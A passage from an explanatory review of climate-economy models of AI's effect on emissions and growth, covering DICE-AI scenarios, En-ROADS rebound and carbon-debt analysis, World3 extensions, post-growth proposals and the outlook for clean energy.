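| | No AI | AI like earlier information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per person in 2100 | 1.8% a year | 2.1% a year | 4.1% a year |
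| Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes of CO₂) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Added by a larger economy | – | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| Added by computing | – | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| Saved by AI applications | – | 8.3 | 12.3 |
| Warming by 2100 | 3.4 °C | 3.5 °C | 4.2 °C |
| Lasting loss of consumption from AI's warming | – | 1.6% | 23% |
| Share of AI's economic gains lost | – | about a fifth | about a quarter |

Even in the fast case, people end up much richer with AI than without it. A well-chosen carbon tax would reduce the loss to 3.6% of AI's gains in the slow case and 1.1% in the fast one. Climate policy also makes AI a better investment, because a less damaged economy earns more from it. In the fast case, the best share of output to invest in AI by 2100 is 5.1% under weak policies and 12.7% if governments hold warming below 2 °C.

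AI applications would have to cut emissions per unit of capital by about 28% in the slow case and 90% in the fast case to keep AI from raising emissions. Ye and colleagues consider this unrealistic in the fast case.

The computing row is the least reliable of these results. Ye and colleagues set AI's initial emissions at 220 million tonnes, based on estimates for data centres in about 2020. That is at least 2.7 times the 2025 estimates for AI alone, though studies differ in what they count. In the fast case, computing emits 40 billion tonnes a year by 2100, more than the whole world's energy use emits now. This would require data centres to keep relying heavily on fossil fuels for the rest of the century. The growth effect is better founded, since a larger economy would emit more in any model unless its energy became cleaner.

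DICE-AI says little about explosive growth. Its fast case reaches about a seventh of the 30% threshold, and only late in the century.

### Rebound and carbon debt

In *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), John Sterman and Jennifer Turliuk used system dynamics, Forrester's method. Sterman directs MIT's System Dynamics Group, and Turliuk runs the company Koru Labs. Their framework is part of En-ROADS, an online climate simulator built by the nonprofit Climate Interactive and MIT's management school.

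Climate Interactive's simulator calculates data centres' emissions by multiplying population, output per person, computing per unit of output, energy per unit of computing, and emissions per unit of energy. Three reinforcing loops drive growth: people find new uses for AI as they gain experience with it, cheaper computing attracts more use, and AI can make the whole economy larger. Two balancing loops, one from costs and one from energy use, hold growth back, but they weaken as the industry gains experience.

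Efficiency gains from experience cannot easily stop total energy use from rising. In an example from Climate Interactive, energy per unit of computing falls by 20% each time capacity doubles, so each doubling still raises total energy use by 60% (2 × 0.8 = 1.6). Total use would fall only if each doubling cut energy per unit by more than half.

In the simulator's baseline, data centres use 810 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026 and nearly 6,500 in 2100, and their emissions rise from about 0.4 to 1.25 billion tonnes. The 2026 electricity figure looks too high, since the IEA's estimate for 2025, which Climate Interactive also cites, is 485 terawatt-hours. But the baseline then has electricity use growing by an average of only 2.8% a year. If use grew from the IEA's estimate at 2025's rate of 17% a year, it would reach 6,500 terawatt-hours in the early 2040s.

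MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) reports that data centres' own emissions add about 0.1 °C of warming by 2100, and that making AI four times as energy-efficient barely changes this. If AI eventually makes the world economy 25% larger, however, warming in 2100 rises from 3.3 °C to 3.6 °C. Sterman calls this indirect rebound and compares it to a family that spends its fuel savings from an electric car on a flight to Disney World. The simulator leaves out this economic boost by default because estimates of its size vary widely.

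Sterman and Turliuk also point out that AI emits now, while any emissions it saves will come later, after people have tested the new technology, raised money for it and built factories. They call the difference a carbon debt. Fast growth makes this debt harder to repay. Suppose each tonne AI emits saves several tonnes elsewhere, but only after ten years. If AI's emissions grow 16% a year, this year's emissions are 4.4 times those of ten years ago, so each tonne emitted then has to save 4.4 tonnes now to cancel them. With 3% growth, 1.3 tonnes would be enough. Even if the savings eventually catch up, the extra warming lasts for decades to millennia, and melted ice sheets don't refreeze.

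Simulator results also suggest that one breakthrough may not help the climate much. Walsh's *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?* describes a test in which AI halves the cost of new nuclear power plants. Nuclear power grew much faster and replaced coal and gas, but it also replaced wind and solar farms that companies would otherwise have built, so the climate benefit was negligible.

### Loop diagrams and a new run of World3

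Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker (2025), in *Limits to AI Growth*, apply the ideas of *The Limits to Growth* (1972) to the AI industry. They draw causal loop diagrams, in which arrows connect quantities that affect one another. In the basic pattern, a reinforcing loop drives growth, as when larger models attract investment that pays for still larger ones, and a balancing loop slows that growth as it approaches a limit. They list six barriers: diminishing returns, a shortage of training data, weak returns on investment, a shortage of energy, pressure to account for environmental damage, and organised public resistance.

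The diagrams have no equations to simulate, so they cannot give dates or show which loop is strongest. They are more useful for explaining why a solution to one barrier may fail. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that the industry's responses keep growth going for a time while shifting the social and environmental harms onto other people. They fear this could lead to overshoot and collapse, because continued growth may damage the resources it depends on.

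Some of the barriers they describe look weaker than they did in early 2025. They cite an estimate that raising a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million improved its success rate at writing programs from 65% to 75%, and that a trillion-dollar budget would achieve just over 91%. The estimate holds training methods fixed. If methods improve three- to sixfold a year, in five to eight years they would match the 10,000-fold budget increase from $100 million to $1 trillion, without any extra spending. Public resistance is harder to dismiss, since better methods and more money may not overcome it.

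*Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker, 2025) adds AI to the standard run of the 2004 version of the World3 simulation, as a third source of pollution alongside industry and farming. AI takes a share of industrial output, and each unit of it produces lower carbon emissions and less electronic waste as computing becomes more efficient. Pollution peaked later than in the original run, and the peak was 4% higher. In 2100 pollution was 45% higher, although by then it was falling in both runs.

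Guliyeva and colleagues added a source of pollution to the model and changed nothing else, so the direction of this result was predictable. In their version, AI doesn't raise output, save resources or improve farming. They describe the work as a proof of concept and warn that every coefficient could be wrong by a factor of ten. Their run ends in collapse, but the original run also collapses, because of resource depletion.

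### The post-growth position

AI researchers use "the alignment problem" to mean the difficulty of making AI systems act as people intend. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* extends the term to economies and argues that the problem is the economy in which companies develop AI. If an economy aims at endless growth, AI built within it is likely to serve that aim at the expense of human wellbeing and the environment.

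The paper's solution comes from post-growth economics, which holds that rich countries should pursue wellbeing, fairness and sustainability instead of higher GDP. Post-growth economists argue that output remains closely tied to energy and material use, and that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people have met their needs. For AI, the paper proposes aiming for enough rather than as much as possible, capping resource use, treating AI as a shared resource, and favouring tools that people control over systems that act on their own.

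A cap deals with the rebound effect directly. As factories became more efficient, people could still buy more products, but the factories' total energy use could not exceed the cap.

A cap on resources doesn't require an end to GDP growth, however. In DICE-AI, a carbon tax preserves more than 96% of AI's economic gains, which suggests that pricing pollution could achieve most of what a cap would. Post-growth economists could reply that the model measures only climate damage, while the paper counts seven of nine "planetary boundaries" already crossed, including limits for other kinds of environmental damage. But a country that caps its industry could fall behind rivals that don't, so a cap would probably need international agreement, as would a carbon tax high enough to hold back an industrial explosion.

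### Whether AI could speed up clean energy

The IEA is more optimistic about AI's benefits. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that wide use of existing AI applications, such as finding methane leaks and fitting more wind and solar power into the grid, could cut emissions in 2035 by about 5% of the total from energy. At today's level that would be 1.9 billion tonnes, ten times what data centres emit.

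The IEA's figure is an estimate of potential savings, and Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that the energy industry has been slow to realise them. The campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026) found that only 26% of the claims it examined about AI helping the climate cited published research. DICE-AI assumes that AI saves 3 billion tonnes in 2035, more than the IEA estimates, and still projects that AI raises emissions.

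The Norwegian oil and gas company Equinor credited new seismic technology and AI with 27 discoveries. A study in *npj Climate Action* modelled AI making both fossil fuel and renewable energy companies more productive. Common Dreams reports that emissions in the model rose by 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes a year, because cheaper oil and gas added more emissions than cheaper clean power avoided. Two of the researchers run a campaign against oil and gas companies' use of AI, so independent modelling would be valuable.

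The stronger reason for optimism is that solar power is growing fast without help from AI. World solar generation rose by about 29% in 2024, to roughly 2,100 terawatt-hours, and had doubled in three years. The 2024 increase of about 470 terawatt-hours was nearly as much electricity as all data centres used in 2025, and almost seven times the growth in their use in 2025. According to Dezeen, the research firm BloombergNEF expects electricity demand to grow 75% by 2050, with renewables meeting most of the increase and energy emissions falling 22%. That would still lead to 2.6 °C of warming by 2100.

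Solar power is growing fast enough to supply data centres, but a solar farm that supplies a data centre is not replacing a coal plant. Sterman makes the same point about a technology company that bought power from an existing nuclear plant and called its data centre carbon-free. The plant produced no more power than before, so its other customers had to draw on a grid that runs mostly on coal and gas. Goldman Sachs expects fossil fuels to meet about 60% of the growth in data centres' demand. At the UN climate talks in November 2026, the host, Turkey, and the International Telecommunication Union launched a voluntary pledge for companies and countries to run data centres on clean power. The pledge is much weaker than the carbon price on which the hopeful results in both DICE-AI and En-ROADS depend.

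### Higher damage or collapse

DICE-AI is very unlikely to produce a collapse, because of how it represents damage. In its formula, 4.2 °C of warming reduces output by about 6% before any adaptation, which equals a year and a half of growth at 4.1%. The loss reaches half of output only at 12 °C, where Balbi and Lingam think large areas could become uninhabitable for most mammals. In the model, warming reduces what people can consume and invest each year but destroys no factories or farmland. The model also assumes a planner who foresees the damage, even when climate policy is weak.

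En-ROADS includes delays and subtracts climate damage from output, but the published AI runs show growth continuing in a hotter world. Neither climate model links pollution, food and industry as World3 does, so the fact that their results show no collapse is weak evidence that one couldn't happen.

Carbon dioxide meets the main condition for overshoot, since the air's capacity to absorb it safely is a stock that people are using up. People can emit roughly 1,000 billion more tonnes before warming is likely to pass 2 °C, about 25 years of emissions at the present rate. By the formula for a fixed stock, if output grew 30% a year and emissions per unit of output fell 3% a year, that stock would last less than eight years, and many power stations take nearly that long to plan and build. An industrial explosion that ran on solar power would avoid most of these emissions, but its first few doublings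 would have to rely on today's energy system, which still runs mainly on fossil fuels.
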